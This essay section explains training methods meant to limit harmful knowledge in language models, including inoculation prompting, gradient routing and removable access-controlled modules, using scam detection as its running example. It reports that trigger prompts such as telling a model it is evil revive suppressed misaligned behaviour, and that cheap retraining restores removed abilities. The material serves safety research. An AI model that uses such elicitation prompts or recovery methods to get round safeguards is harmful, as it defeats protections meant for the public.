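Classifying a fraud warning in short segments could be more precise than flagging the whole page, because the classifier might pass the advice at the end of an FTC guide and flag only the part about the scammer's method. But the model would then learn to stop just when it starts to explain the method, so a grandmother who asked why the scammer's voice sounded so real might get an incomplete answer.

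### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

*Inoculation prompting* applies the idea of a label to training after pretraining. When examples teach something useful along with something unwanted, the developer adds a prompt that explicitly asks for the unwanted behavior, then removes that request after training. The model learns to behave badly when asked, so it is less likely to do so at other times. Slocum and colleagues' models, which stopped stating false facts when they were no longer told to pretend, seem to have learned in a similar way.

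In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained models on insecure code while telling them, "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Without that prompt, such training can cause emergent misalignment, but these models rarely showed it under ordinary instructions.

The bad behaviour was still easy to bring back. Telling the models that they were evil was enough, and telling them that they wrote insecure code also worked to some degree. Even telling them to write *secure* code brought some of it back, which is worrying because a customer might give such an instruction with good intentions.

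Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) found that a prompt works better if it produces the bad behaviour before training. Suppose every training example contains insecure code, and the untrained model writes such code 5 percent of the time without the prompt and 80 percent of the time with it. Training then has to close a gap of 95 points without the prompt, but only 20 points with it. The smaller the gap, the less training changes the model. Measuring the gap takes little compute, so developers can try many prompts before starting a training run.

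Finding a strong enough prompt can be difficult, because a model that has learned to refuse may not follow it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour. The researchers tried ten wordings of one prompt and got the best results by asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". For some behaviours, no prompt worked well. The paper's alternative is an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that the developer attaches before training and can remove afterwards. It serves the same purpose as the prompt but doesn't rely on the model following an instruction.

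Inoculation makes a model less inclined to do harm without removing its knowledge of how. This suits a company that controls the prompts and wants a model that understands fraud but doesn't commit it. It offers almost no protection if an attacker writes the prompt.

### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

*Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, confines what a model learns from flagged text to chosen parameters. The developer adds some parameters to the model, directs the learning from flagged text into them, and deletes them at the end. For the rest of the model, each training step has the form

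new value = old value − step size × m × slope

where the slope is how fast the prediction error changes with the parameter. The switch m is 1 for ordinary text and 0 for flagged text. The main part of the model can therefore read a scam message and help predict its words without changing in response to it. With Rathi and Radford's loss masking, by contrast, no parameters learn to predict the flagged words.

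The method can also tolerate some missed labels. Suppose the classifier misses a scam message in which the next words are "gift card". If the main part, working alone, gives those words a probability of 0.2, training pushes their score up with a strength of 0.8 (1 − 0.2). If the removable part is also active and has already learned about scams from flagged text, the probability may be 0.8, and the push is only 0.2. The main part then learns a quarter as much from the missed message at that point. Deletion lacks this protection because a model trained on filtered data has no removable part to absorb what it learns from the scams that get through.

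The results depend on where the developer blocks the learning. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares three versions of the technique by removing biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. The original version, which still lets flagged text change certain layers in the main part of the model, did about as well as a mild data filter but needed more computation. A newer version, *selective gradient masking*, kept more general knowledge and more knowledge of subjects close to biology when the same amount of biology knowledge was removed.

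Gradient routing relies on storing different knowledge in different parameters. Orgad and colleagues couldn't prune facts out of a finished model without damaging the rest, but with routing, developers choose where the facts go before the model learns them. Even so, the main part of the model will learn any fact that an unflagged warning shares with a scam script.

### One model with the knowledge and one without

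The developer can keep the removable part for trusted users and delete it for everyone else. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an advantage over filtering, because one training run can produce both a model with the dangerous ability and one without it.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model with a separate module for each of four subjects that have both good and dangerous uses. In the main experiment on these subjects, the model had about 800 million parameters and was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text. Each module had 49.2 million parameters, about 6 percent of the main model's size. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run gives 16 combinations.

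This would let an AI developer copy Microsoft's practice of giving different partners different amounts of detail. A hospital's security staff could use a model with the module on computer attacks, while the public version leaves it out. In this experiment, however, the researchers labeled whole datasets, so they already knew each text's subject. A developer sorting ordinary web pages would have to rely on a classifier.

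Researchers have also used routing in later stages of training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and confines unintended behaviour to an adapter. Cloud and colleagues had shown this only in a toy program with 273,000 parameters that moved around a five-by-five grid. The new experiments used models with up to 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and up to 32 billion for training on examples. These models are still much smaller than the leading ones, but the results suggest that the method isn't limited to toy programs.

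Access control suits some harms better than others. A biosafety officer or a hospital administrator can prove who she is, so a company can give her the fuller model. But a grandmother who has just had a strange phone call and the scammer who made it are both ordinary members of the public. If only trusted users get the module that contains knowledge of fraud, she will be using the model without it.

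If developers publish a model's parameters, others can try to retrain it to recover what was removed. Removing a module protects against this at best as well as filtering the training data does, and filtering can be cheap to undo. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance and cost about $80 for the largest model. They tested filtering, not removable modules, but an attacker with the right data could try the same retraining on a model whose module was removed.

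### When a label is wrong

Every one of these methods starts with a classifier or a person deciding which text is harmful. The consequences of a mistake differ.

| Method | A fraud warning flagged by mistake | A scam script that nobody flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The model learns nothing from it. | The model learns from it as usual. |
| Rewriting | The model learns from a simplified version, or from a refusal if the score was 4 or 5. | The model learns from it as usual. |
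| Labelling | The model learns the whole warning but associates it with harmful text. | The model learns the script as acceptable writing. |
| Inoculation prompting | The model learns to give the warning mainly when a prompt asks for bad behaviour. | The model may pick up the behaviour by default. |
| Removable parts | The warning's content goes into the removable part and disappears with it. | Part of the script's content may still go into the removable part. |

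Labelling does the least damage when a classifier flags too much, because the text stays in the training data. But many such mistakes would change what the label means. In the earlier example based on Mendu and colleagues' figures, fewer than half of the flagged pages were harmful. If a developer labelled all the flagged pages, the model would learn that the label marks a subject rather than harm, and a program that avoided the label would avoid the subject too.

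Harmful text that a classifier misses does less damage when developers use removable parts than when they rely on deletion. A developer could therefore flag only the clearest scam scripts, leave the doubtful pages alone, and hope that the removable part absorbs most of what the unflagged scams teach. This would leave many warnings unflagged. But the removable part could also absorb some of what those warnings teach, because they contain words it has learned to predict, and the main part would then learn less from them than it should. Researchers could measure this loss by removing the part trained on scams and testing whether the remaining model still recognises a scam.
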